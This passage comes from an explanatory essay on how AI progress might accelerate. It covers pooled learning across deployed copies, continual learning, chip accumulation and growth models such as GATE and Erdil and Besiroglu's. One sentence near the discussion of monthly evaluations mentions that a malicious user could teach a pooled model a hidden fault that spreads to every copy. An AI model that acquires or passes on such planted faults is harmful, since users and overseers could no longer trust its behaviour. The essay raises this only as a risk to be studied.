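The lower bound is therefore only as reliable as the model's list of obstacles. The argument is strongest for the assumption that hardware stays fixed, because companies will almost certainly keep buying chips, and more chips can only help. But it is weaker for a forecast as a whole. A forecaster can fairly say that, if the rest of the equation is right, pooled learning would make progress faster than the equation predicts.

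### More labour or more intelligence

Ord's more basic objection is that when *A* measures efficiency, the equations describe what he calls a "labour explosion", in which a company could go from a thousand AI researchers to a billion, all as capable as the original thousand. I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion was about machines that design better machines than people could. Ord concludes that "*actually modelling an intelligence explosion*" remains to be done.

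Eth and Davidson try to account for greater capability by converting it into labour. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it raises AI systems' productivity as much as doubling their number would. This works when a larger number of ordinary researchers could eventually get the same result. With λ = 0.5, a researcher who gets four times as much from every experiment is worth sixteen ordinary ones. But if a problem needs an idea that no ordinary researcher would ever have, no number of them can replace a researcher who has it. The AI Futures Project also considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

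Including research taste in the model partly addresses Ord's objection, because a better researcher can achieve more without being counted as an additional worker. However, the model then treats a superhuman researcher as an extreme version of a human one, and its forecasts depend on how far that comparison holds. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the same gap in their own work. They do not model the possibility that superhuman AI finds qualitatively new ways to make progress, so they expect to underestimate the chance of very fast outcomes.

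Some of the forecasters take qualitative advantages seriously outside their models. In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered whether AI would need to learn as efficiently as people do before it could automate research. He thought it might not, because "the ability to learn from the whole fleet of deployed agents" could make up for the large amount of data that current methods need. He based his personal forecast on this intuition, among others, and on the model, which has no stage in which copies learn from one another.

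## The view that learning pooled across copies will matter most

Some writers think that learning shared between copies, which the models above leave out, will drive most AI progress once AI systems can do most jobs. People become good at their work mainly by doing it. A model with a million copies at work could pool experience from every occupation at once. On this view, a forecaster who counts the copies only as a million extra workers leaves out the main source of progress.

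### A million copies learning for one day

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt quantified this in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), a forecast of large language models in 2030. He imagined a company whose chatbot has millions of users. Each copy sends weight updates from its conversations to a central server, which averages them and sends the average to all copies. Steinhardt credits this idea to Hinton.

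How fast the model learns this way depends on how many copies run at once, how quickly they gather data, and whether the training algorithm can use so much data at the same time. Steinhardt was not worried about the algorithm, because batch sizes (the amount of data used for a single weight update) in the millions were already routine. Larger batches lose little efficiency up to a "critical batch size", beyond which the extra data mostly repeats the same correction.

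Steinhardt estimated the number of copies in two ways, the first based on hardware. The computation that trained GPT-3 could also have generated about 900 billion tokens. He assumed that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, so those tokens equal 3,400 years of human thought. For a model trained in 2030, he projected 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. If training takes no more than 1.2 years, the company must have enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

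The second estimate starts from demand. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023. If each requested a few minutes' worth of text, the copies together produced about 50,000 person-days of text each day. Twenty times as much use, or roughly 250 million daily users, would bring the daily total to a million person-days.

A million copies of a model that learn for one day gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years. Steinhardt rounded this to 2,500 "human-equivalent years" of learning per day, and put the figure for GPT-4 at 125. He thought parallel learning might be one of the most important advantages AI systems have, because a model could use it to quickly learn any skill it lacked.

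The figure assumes that no two copies learn the same thing, and that a copy learns as much from a day's experience as a person would. One reader of Steinhardt's post objected to measuring a model's learning in years of human study. A person with 2,500 years to study would look for gaps in their own knowledge, pursue long projects and connect one subject with another. A chatbot answers whatever people ask, and people tend to ask about things they expect it to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of how much experience a company could collect in a day, but a poor measure of how much a model would learn from it.

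### Firms that merge what their workers learn

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, applied the idea to whole companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He supposes that AI systems can do anything a person can, and describes a company that employs nothing else. (He gave the description only a 25% chance of being roughly right.)

Such a company could copy an entire team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could afford to train each worker far more deeply than any person is trained, since the cost would be spread across thousands of copies. It would also make cheaper specialists through *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another.

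The larger change comes from merging what the copies learn. A human chief executive knows the company through meetings and filtered reports. Patel imagines a central model that sends out specialised copies of itself and then absorbs what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. He calls it "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He expects it to absorb this knowledge through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, targeted edits to the weights, and averaging.

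AI firms could also copy themselves. Patel borrows the essayist Gwern Branwen's observation that excellent companies do not clone themselves, because they consist of people and each new branch has to hire and train its own. A company made of software could copy its staff and working habits into a new firm. Good ways of working would then spread because the firms that had them made more copies of themselves.

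Patel does not expect one firm to take over the whole economy, because a company's internal plans need the outside test of profits and losses, and a very large company risks drifting away from what its customers want. He pays less attention to whether merging would work as well as he describes. He expects almost no miscommunication between copies, but if copies of one AI manager replaced Google's 30,000 middle managers, as he suggests, they would all share its blind spots.

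### One model that learns every job

Patel thinks this is some way off, because today's models do not learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to build language model tools for his podcast. He rates the models' work at five out of ten and says it did not improve. His human editors improved because they noticed and remembered small things, while a model forgets a user's preferences when the session ends. He compares giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending that student away and giving the next student notes on the attempt.

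If continual learning did work, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would take jobs throughout the economy, learn them as people do, and combine what they learned. The model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and he thinks it might soon become superintelligent even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

Pooled learning is a different source of progress from the one in the research equation, where AI improves because researchers find better algorithms. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that forecasts of software-only growth, and those that add better hardware, neglect pooled learning, which he expects to be the main driver of progress after human-level AI. If he is right, the pace depends on how much work the model does and how varied that work is. Copies that handle insurance claims would contribute to progress,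 as would copies that do AI research. The fastest growth would also come after AI systems had spread through the economy, whereas in a software-only forecast it could all happen inside one company.

The date depends on when continual learning arrives. In June 2025 Patel put even odds on AI learning white-collar work as quickly and easily as a person by 2032. Others were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution within the year. In August 2026 Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development. He expects a crude first version, then perhaps five to ten years of improvement before it matches human learning. The curve would then steepen over several years, without a sudden jump.

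### From the agents back to the central model

The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel how pooling might work. Each agent would have a small general core and the knowledge its job requires. The agents would send what they learned on the job back to a central "hive mind" model, which would distil the lessons from many agents in one batch.

Steinhardt's server averages weight updates, so all the copies must keep nearly the same weights. Distillation trains the central model on what the agents do, so the agents can specialise and even differ in design. Working in batches also lets the developer discard bad lessons before every copy receives them. The drawback is that each agent has only its own lessons until the next batch. Capability would rise in steps, and the lessons of one batch could contribute to the next only after the central model had absorbed them and new agents had started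 work.

Batches may also help with *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of new training to overwrite what a model already knows. Developers reduce it by mixing old data with the new, which is easier to do in one large session than after every conversation. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, reports a related point from Millidge that a memory in a neural network points to patterns spread across the network rather than holding information directly. Learning that changes those patterns can therefore leave old memories pointing to the wrong place.

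Patel thinks the deeper obstacle is *sample efficiency*, or how much a learner gains from each example. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he accepts a rough figure that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. That would cancel the advantage Steinhardt describes, because a million copies that each learned a millionth as much in a day as a person does would together learn only as much as one person, though every copy would receive the result.

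The systems deployed so far that pool learning have avoided this problem by learning one thing all their users have in common. Cursor's autocompletion model, for instance, learns from more than 400 million requests a day which edits programmers accept. One company's practices come up far too rarely to be learned like that.

Models learn much more efficiently from text they have just read than through training, and Patel's preferred solution, *on-policy self-distillation*, uses this. After a long session, the model with the session in its memory acts as the teacher, and the same model without it acts as the student. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights to bring its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to write a test of success, and the student gets a correction on every token, whereas ordinary trial-and-error training may give one score for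 the whole attempt. Patel also discusses "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of its job and practise in it. This is more speculative, because most workplaces are much harder to simulate than a board game.

He pictures an AI system at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week and then receives a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model distils what the system learned. The model would first learn work close to what it could already do, and each round would let it learn further kinds of work.

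The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June 2025 essay, pointed out that efficient learning may need a great deal of computation. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, using the same amount of computation, could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one such run and would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concluded that AI systems will either remain less sample-efficient than people for some time or have to use more computation on each example. In the second case, chips would limit how fast the copies could learn, however much experience they collected.

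### Diminishing returns and the leader's advantage

Patel himself expects each extra copy to add less. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies, in which case *N* copies would learn *N*^γ times as much as one, with γ below 1.

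He gives no value for γ. The table uses three possible values, assuming that one copy working alone learns as much in a day as a person does.

| γ | What a million copies learn in a day | What a rival with a tenth as many copies learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 years' worth | 10% as much as the leader |
| 0.5 | 2.7 years' worth | 32% as much |
| 0.25 | One month's worth | 56% as much |

In the bottom row, the model still learns about thirty times as fast as a person, but Steinhardt's 2,500 years become only a month. The exponent probably varies between jobs. There may be little new to learn from routine consulting after the first thousand engagements, but in medicine or scientific research rare cases matter a good deal, and a very large fleet would keep finding them.

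Diminishing returns also help competitors. In December 2025, Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market. He thought other companies would see how the feature worked and copy it, and that earlier data advantages, such as having more chatbot users, had done very little to reduce competition.

By August 2026 Patel gave more weight to the leader's advantage. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he argues that deployment will become part of training, and that the returns to being ahead will then accelerate. The best model will attract the most users and the hardest work, learn the most from them, and improve further. Companies will therefore want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. With continual learning, that delay would have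 meant four months of lost experience. He also expects companies to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, and perhaps to keep their best models from customers who refuse.

Accelerating returns are compatible with a power law, but only if customers respond strongly to quality. Suppose a model's capability is the total of what it has learned. With γ = 0.5, a model that is 10% ahead needs over 21% more copies at work than its rival to widen its percentage lead. With γ = 0.25, it needs over 46% more. If customers are slow to switch, or if the better model costs more, its percentage lead shrinks even though it learns more each day than its rival. Rivals can also recover part of what the leader has learned by training on its outputs.

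A separate advantage comes from learning that stays with one customer. A model that had worked at a company for months would be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, and Patel expects AI companies to charge for that. This advantage doesn't require pooling, and it would help a small AI company keep its customers as much as it would help a large one. Pooling is technically harder, as Patel acknowledges, because the developer has to merge many separately changed sets of weights into one model. It may also be harder to sell, because a law firm that wants a model to learn its methods might not want a competitor to receive them in the next update.

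Cost may determine whether users have private versions of a model or share one that pools what its copies learn. Chips run a set of weights efficiently only when they handle many requests together, and Patel estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 at a time. A large company could keep that many requests going on its own version of the weights, while a single user with a private version might pay a hundred times as much for each answer. Large organisations could then keep what their copies learn private, and most of the pooled learning would come from individuals and small firms.

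Constant updates would also make AI systems harder to test and control. Test results from before a model's release would be less reliable a month later, so Patel suggests that any government evaluations be monthly or quarterly. He also warns that a malicious user could teach the model a hidden fault, which pooling would spread to everyone else's copies.

### A collective that trains itself

Kokotajlo agrees with Patel that learning on the job is important, but he expects AI systems to have it sooner. In his reply to the June essay, reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (Mowshowitz, 2025), Kokotajlo gave continual learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research that would produce it. Patel finds this implausible. Researchers have looked for a humanlike learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts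 that AI systems without a child's ability to learn will find it.

Responding to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo argued that an AI's copies could learn well collectively even if each copy learned badly. The copies at an AI company might notice from customers' complaints and records of failed work that they lacked some skill. They could then do the work of thousands of engineers, building practice tasks with automatic scoring, training on them and updating the weights. The collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could gather it. If a person needs a year of experience to learn a skill, 20,000 copies could collect a thousand years of experience in 18 days.

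The main remaining disagreement is over the cost of training each skill. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training program for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task, whereas the biologist learns each task as it comes up. Such programs would be much cheaper in Kokotajlo's collective because AI systems would build them, but the collective would still have to identify each skill and train for it separately.

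Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has considered what would happen if AI systems built their own training tasks. It accepts that progress could accelerate, as it could with automated research, but sees no reason to expect a threshold at which the acceleration would suddenly become rapid. At the time of writing, AI systems still struggled to build good tasks without help, and a gradual increase seemed more likely.

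If Kokotajlo is right, pooled learning speeds up progress before any single copy can learn as a person does, and the gains come one skill at a time. The advantage would go to the company with the most AI labour and computing power to use for training tasks. Having the most users would still help, because their complaints show what the model cannot do, but it would matter less than in Patel's account. Kokotajlo accepts that this method can't teach some skills. A company can't send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars, for example, and when chances to practise are this rare, AI systems may have to wait for real events to learn from.

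### Better notes instead of new weights

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the goal that Patel and Millidge share. In his newsletter Interconnects, he argued in 2025 that AI systems don't need to learn like people, just as aircraft don't need to fly like birds. He expects language models to keep learning after release by making better use of information that the developer stores outside the weights.

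Lambert thinks models seem unable to learn a job mostly because nobody has given them the information the job depends on. Everything he had published in his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, according to an estimate from GPT-5 Pro. Some models could already take in that much at once, but he had never tried giving them all of it. He thinks a system that searched a worker's past documents, messages and results before each task would look the same as one that learned continually. He expected better tools for this in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

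Mowshowitz makes a similar case against the saxophone comparison. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, write programs to help itself, and restart from the same state as often as its user likes. He adds that employers spend years training people, but few have put comparable effort into preparing an AI system for one job.

Patel replies that Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context but has only about 0.075 bits of weights for each token it was trained on, a 35-million-fold difference. He also thinks this compression is useful in itself, because people understand things better when they keep the main ideas and lose the details.

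This argument is stronger for pooling than for single jobs. Six months of one editor's work might fit in a model's working memory, or in files it can search. The experience of a million copies would not fit in working memory, so each copy would have to search an enormous archive for the few relevant pages. Skills that nobody can put into words would never get into the archive. But many jobs may depend mostly on facts about one employer, and for those jobs Lambert's approach could provide most of the benefit without changing the weights.

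If he is right, capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power and the amount of information a model can use, and does not accelerate sharply when someone solves continual learning. The most widely used model also gains little from its popularity. Notes are only text, so a customer who controls them can give them to a competitor's model, much as programmers can already start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code.

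## The view that growing chip stocks and replaced labour will matter most

A company that pools what its AI copies learn still needs chips to run them, and it buys those chips partly with money the copies earn. Some economists and forecasters expect this loop between output and investment to drive most of the change. They think AI differs from earlier technology mainly because it turns labour into something people can buy more of. Software-only models leave out the loop because, in them, AI's success doesn't affect the supply of chips.

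The loop has two parts. *Hardware accumulation* is growth in the stock of AI chips through investment, including investment that AI's own output pays for. *Labour substitution* means AI systems doing work that people used to do. Each has little effect without the other, because extra chips are of little use if AI can do only a few jobs, and even an AI system that can do every job won't add much if there are only enough chips to run a thousand copies.

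### Labour that money can buy

A standard formula for an economy's yearly output is

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

*K* is capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment, and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent α, usually about 0.3, sets how much capital contributes. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the same workers must run twice as many machines.

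Suppose people save a fraction *s* of output and invest it, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Capital then changes at the rate

dK/dt = sY − δK

With a fixed workforce, each new machine adds less output than the one before, but it wears out just as fast. Eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines, and growth stops. Rich countries have avoided this because their technology improved and their populations grew. Saving more would not have been enough, since workers can't be manufactured as machines can.

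Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what happens if investment can buy AI workers at a cost of c̄ dollars each. Let *W* be the total value of the capital and the AI workers, so that W = K + c̄L. (Human workers soon become a small part of the workforce, so the derivation ignores them.) Investors get the most output by putting a fraction α of this wealth into capital and the rest into AI workers, which gives K = αW and L = (1−α)W/c̄. Substituting these into the formula, with a constant *A* in front for the level of technology, gives

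Y = A α^α ((1−α)/c̄)^(1−α) W

Output is now proportional to *W*, so the next dollar of investment adds as much as the last one, however large the economy already is. If little wears out, *W* grows by *sY* a year, and the growth rate of the whole economy is

g = s A α^α ((1−α)/c̄)^(1−α)

The economy can keep growing at this rate with no improvement in technology. Doubling the saving rate doubles growth, and halving the cost of an AI worker multiplies it by about 1.6.

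Erdil and Besiroglu choose *A* so that the formula matches the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. With α = 0.3, the growth rate is then 1262 × s × c̄^(−0.7). They base c̄ on the cost of matching a human brain. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu price at about $15,000 on 2023 hardware. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second raises the cost to $150,000.

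| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly growth if people save 20% | Yearly growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 300% |

The bottom row applies once chips are ten times cheaper. That would take a little over eight years if their price kept halving every two and a half years, the trend that Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

They call growth explosive when world output in some year is at least 30% above its previous peak. With a $15,000 worker and a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, growth just meets that standard. But growth in this model stays at 30%, whereas explosive growth in the research equation keeps getting faster.

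### How firm the growth rate is

The result depends heavily on what chips cost and how long they last. *GATE* (2025), a later paper from Epoch AI, puts the price of an H100 chip at about $30,000 and its speed at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. One brain's worth of computation would then cost twice what Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, and growth at 20% saving would drop from 30% to 19%. The paper also estimates that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value to wear and obsolescence each year. Since labour has a weight of 0.7 in the formula, this would take another 21 percentage points off growth, more than the 19% that remained.

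At those prices, buying AI workers would not sustain growth without more saving or better technology. However, ten years of falling chip prices would cut the price of each AI worker to a sixteenth and raise the 19% to about 130%, far more than the loss from wear. The calculation is therefore better evidence about an economy in the 2030s than about one that gets human-level AI at 2025 prices.

Jobs that need a body cost more to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot for work such as spot welding at about $100,000. Adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would lower growth from 30% to 7%, although robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. A rush to buy AI workers could also raise the price of chips, which the formula holds constant.

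Delays in turning investment into working equipment slow growth without stopping it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an average delay of one year lowers a 30% growth rate to 24%, and an average delay of three years lowers it to 19%. They consider this a minor reduction, but the three-year delay cuts the growth rate by more than a third.

Another objection is that demand might not keep up with output. When the human population doubles, the number of customers doubles too, but AI workers buy nothing for themselves. The extra output has to go to the same people, who might not want much more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new inventions. They accept that explosive growth would be much harder if AI did not also speed up research.

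They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their main addition to a software-only forecast is a rule for the chip supply. In the formula *L* = *C*·*A*, the number of chips would depend on past output, so AI labour would grow even if nobody improved the algorithms.

### Production, research or both

In the calculation above, AI does all the work of production and none of the research. Trammell and Korinek compare this case with the reverse in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of economists' models. They conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions.

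Their simplest example has machines that can do everything a worker can:

Y = AK + BL

Here *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and *B* is the output of one person. The human part of output, *BL*, stays roughly constant while *AK* grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. If better technology also raises *A*, growth is explosive. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

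Rapid growth may not require machines to replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines can build other machines without help, but consumer goods still need human workers. The stock of machines then grows rapidly, and consumption grows at α times that rate. Rapid progress in AI may not be necessary either. As a country gets richer, its wages rise, and at some wage even an expensive robot is worth building. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, Trammell and Korinek expect them to become profitable eventually.

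Automating research alone has a less certain effect. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the returns to research in the US economy at about a third, and automated research sustains its own growth only if the returns are at least 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if the population grows by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Progress could still be rapid at first, as companies shift chips into research, and this burst might last long enough for researchers to find out how to automate production.

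Some fields have much higher returns. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving it, which suggests returns of about 5 if the field owes little to advances elsewhere. For software, Trammell and Korinek use Eth and Davidson's estimates. Returns for the whole economy could also be higher with AI researchers, since a company could run many copies of the best one. People who join a growing human research workforce are, on average, less able than those already in it, and correcting for this raises the estimate from a third to three fifths.

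Automating both production and research makes explosive growth much easier to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu show that it occurs whenever

(returns to research) + (returns to scale in production) > 1

If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, the returns to scale are 1, and any positive returns to research are enough for progress to speed up. If the returns to research are 0.32, the returns to scale can be as low as 0.68. In a software-only model, by contrast, the returns to research must be above 1, because more output does not bring more chips. A forecaster's conclusion that progress must slow down because the returns for software are 0.7 therefore holds only if AI earns nothing that its owners can reinvest.

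Natural resources can limit growth when AI automates production but not research. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology improves at a constant rate, growth in this case is not explosive but settles at that rate divided by the share of production that comes from land and other fixed resources. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year with a resource share of 5%, and by 10% with a share of 10%. It would grow by 1.5% a year in an economy where capital's share is a third and people do the rest. If AI automates research too, a 5% resource share lowers the returns to scale only to 0.95, which still satisfies the condition above, so growth can remain explosive. Trammell and Korinek report that the actual share is below 5% and not noticeably rising. It would rise, and growth would eventually stall, if the amount of some resource needed per unit of output could not be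 reduced. They doubt that such a limit is near, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground.

### Train once, deploy many

In the forecasting models so far, doubling the number of chips at most doubles the number of AI workers. Epoch AI argues that it should more than double them, because a company can spread the cost of training one model over every copy, as in Patel's automated firms. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, but each copy needs only a few dozen to run.

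The derivation starts with two assumptions about output *f*(*T*, *I*), where *T* is training compute and *I* is inference compute:

- Running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*)·*I* for some function *g*.
- Developers can exchange one kind of compute for the other. Dividing training compute by any number *x* leaves output unchanged if they multiply inference compute by *x*^*c*.

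A developer can trade training compute against inference compute in several ways. Distilling a large model into a small one uses more training compute and less inference compute. Having a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, does the reverse.

Since the second assumption holds for every *x*, it holds for *x* = *T*, which gives *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I*·*T*^*c*). By the first assumption, the right-hand side equals *g*(1)·*I*·*T*^*c*. As *g*(1) is a constant,

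output ∝ I·T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. In its example, a company spends 10²⁶ operations on training and 10²⁶ on inference. If it doubles inference, it runs twice as many copies and gets twice the output. If it doubles training instead, the model needs half as much computation for each piece of work, so output also doubles. Doubling both quadruples output. With *c* = 0.5, doubling both would multiply output by 2.8, and with *c* = 2, by 8.

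Epoch AI also imagines an economy in which AI systems make chips and use all the new chips to make more. Half the chips do training and half do inference, with *c* = 1. If *K* is the stock of chips, then

dK/dt = ½KT, dT/dt = ½K

When both start at 1 and time is measured in years, the chip stock first doubles after 12.6 months, then after another 7.8, then after another 5.2. It becomes infinite after 3.14 years. The dates mean little because chips never wear out in this economy and nothing else is scarce, but the equations show that growth can become explosive without any research.

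Training compute can be traded for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that this does not prevent the gain, because a company that doubles both keeps their ratio the same. Every product also needs some minimum of computation, which is a stricter limit. For example, a model cannot write a word with less than about one operation, so beyond some point further training cannot reduce the computation needed. The derivation also assumes constant prices, but a company that quadrupled its output would probably have to lower them.

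In a software-only forecast, this means a larger chip stock adds more AI labour. With *c* = 1, ten times as many chips provide a hundred times as much AI labour, compared with ten times under *L* = *C*·*A*. However, adding the *T*^*c* term to models such as the AI Futures Project's would count part of the gain twice, because those models already let larger training runs produce better researchers.

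### From investment to output and back

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the loop across the whole economy. At each date, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, new chips, chip research, software research, and other capital. The planner looks ahead and picks the division that gives a typical household the most welfare over time.

Investment in chips adds to the stock, but buying quickly is expensive. Doubling the pace of a rapid expansion more than quadruples the planner's costs, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build and start up. Heat also limits the total, though that limit is distant. Research makes chips and software more efficient, following a version of the research equation with money in place of researchers. Progress slows as each approaches its physical limits. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip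 designs improve only new ones.

The planner then assigns some of the effective compute to training. The size of the largest training run determines the share of human tasks that AI can do. Suppose AI does 10% of tasks at the start, further automation begins at 10³¹ operations, and automating everything takes 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase between those two sizes then automates another 18% of tasks. Extra inference can make up for some training, so giving a model a hundred times as much computation on a hard task might have the same effect as a training run ten times larger.

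The rest of the compute runs what *GATE* calls digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute each worker needs, which is higher for harder tasks. Digital workers and people perform the tasks, which combine with capital and natural resources to produce output. The tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do limit how much the others add to output. A user can choose whether people who lose their jobs to AI move freely to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce. The planner then has more output to divide, and the cycle starts again.

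Epoch AI's shorter *GATE* article (2025) reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level in early 2025. In the model, much of this spending comes before AI produces much value, because the planner knows how valuable full automation will be. Over roughly a decade of automation, output grows by between 6% and 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average rate. Even with cautious settings, effective compute grows enough within two decades to automate most tasks.

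Some of these results follow from assumptions that are too favourable to AI. With its default settings, GATE immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Real investors do not know how much computation full automation will take, and a company that pays for research gets only part of the benefit, though optional settings can account for both. GATE also assumes that enough computation can automate any task, and that software can replace people in physical work without robots.

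Other assumptions make growth too slow. In this model, technology outside AI never improves, so AI cannot invent a better engine or medicine. Such models usually predict that growth levels off once AI does all the work, because the economy then only adds more of the same inputs. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, which is sensible given errors this large in both directions.

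GATE adds to a software-only forecast a chip supply that responds to AI's current and expected earnings, so heavy spending is possible years before AI can do most jobs. However, GATE has no term for data. Millions of digital workers help pay for the next generation of chips, but what they learn on the job doesn't improve the AI model they run on.

### Loops between research fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models technology as a network of research fields, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. It identifies two feedback loops. In the technological loop, fields speed each other up. For example, better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and those researchers can design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output,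 and a richer economy can pay for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. A simpler model with two fields shows how they add up. Suppose that AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip efficiency and the money spent on chips. Let *r* be the returns to research in a field and *f* the share of its research that AI does. If a 1% increase in AI labour raises output, and therefore spending on chips, by *e*%, growth is explosive when

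f(software)·r(software) + f(chips)·r(chips) + e > 1

If the returns for software are 0.7, a software-only model predicts that progress slows down. Full automation of software research contributes 0.7. If the returns for chips are 5, automating just 5% of chip research adds 0.25. With *e* = 0.1, the total is 1.05, so growth is explosive even though each of the three parts is below 1. A little automation outside software can therefore matter a lot. But the outcome may depend heavily on one uncertain number, since returns of 3 for chips would bring the total down to 0.95.

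Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with values based on trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields, growth in the simulation becomes singular within six years. The six years start when AI can do all software research, a date the simulation does not estimate.

The two-field condition assumes that AI can make up for slow human work on one task by doing more of another. But research may need steps that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

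A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu shows why the speed matters. Suppose AI does most of an economy's tasks in unlimited amounts, people move to the tasks that are left, and these make up a share *h* of the total. Output is then

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

times what it was before automation. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and here it lies between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5 and people still do 10% of the tasks, output is 100 times higher. But it then stops rising, because people can do their tenth only so fast. Each time AI takes over half of the tasks that remain, output goes up fourfold. If that happens every year, growth is enormous. If it takes ten years, growth is about 15% a year, still several times the normal rate but far from a singularity.

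Unlimited AI labour is a generous assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI provided only nine times as much labour as people do on each task, even full automation could raise output no more than tenfold. They also estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Bottlenecks make chips more important, because AI has to supply a great deal of labour on the tasks it can do before the tasks left to people become the main constraint.

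In the network model, progress can accelerate with lower returns to software research, because chip research and the wider economy also contribute. A software-only forecast that gives a 50% chance of acceleration would give a higher chance if it included these feedback loops. The size of the increase depends on how soon AI can do part of the research in fields where experiments involve factories and laboratories.

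### When coal replaced land

The Industrial Revolution is the main historical example of an economy becoming less dependent on a scarce input. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a 2025 study of the British economy by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and stock of capital all grew quickly. If production had still needed as much land as before, land would have become scarce and rents would have risen sharply. Rents stayed almost flat, so the economy must have become less dependent on land.

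The essay attributes the takeoff in growth to steam power. Cities and small-scale industry had been growing for two centuries, but they were still limited by the land that supplied food, fuel and animal power. Coal could replace much of that land, and growth took off at about the time it did. By contrast, the invention of farming raised productivity by a comparable amount but left people as dependent on land as ever.

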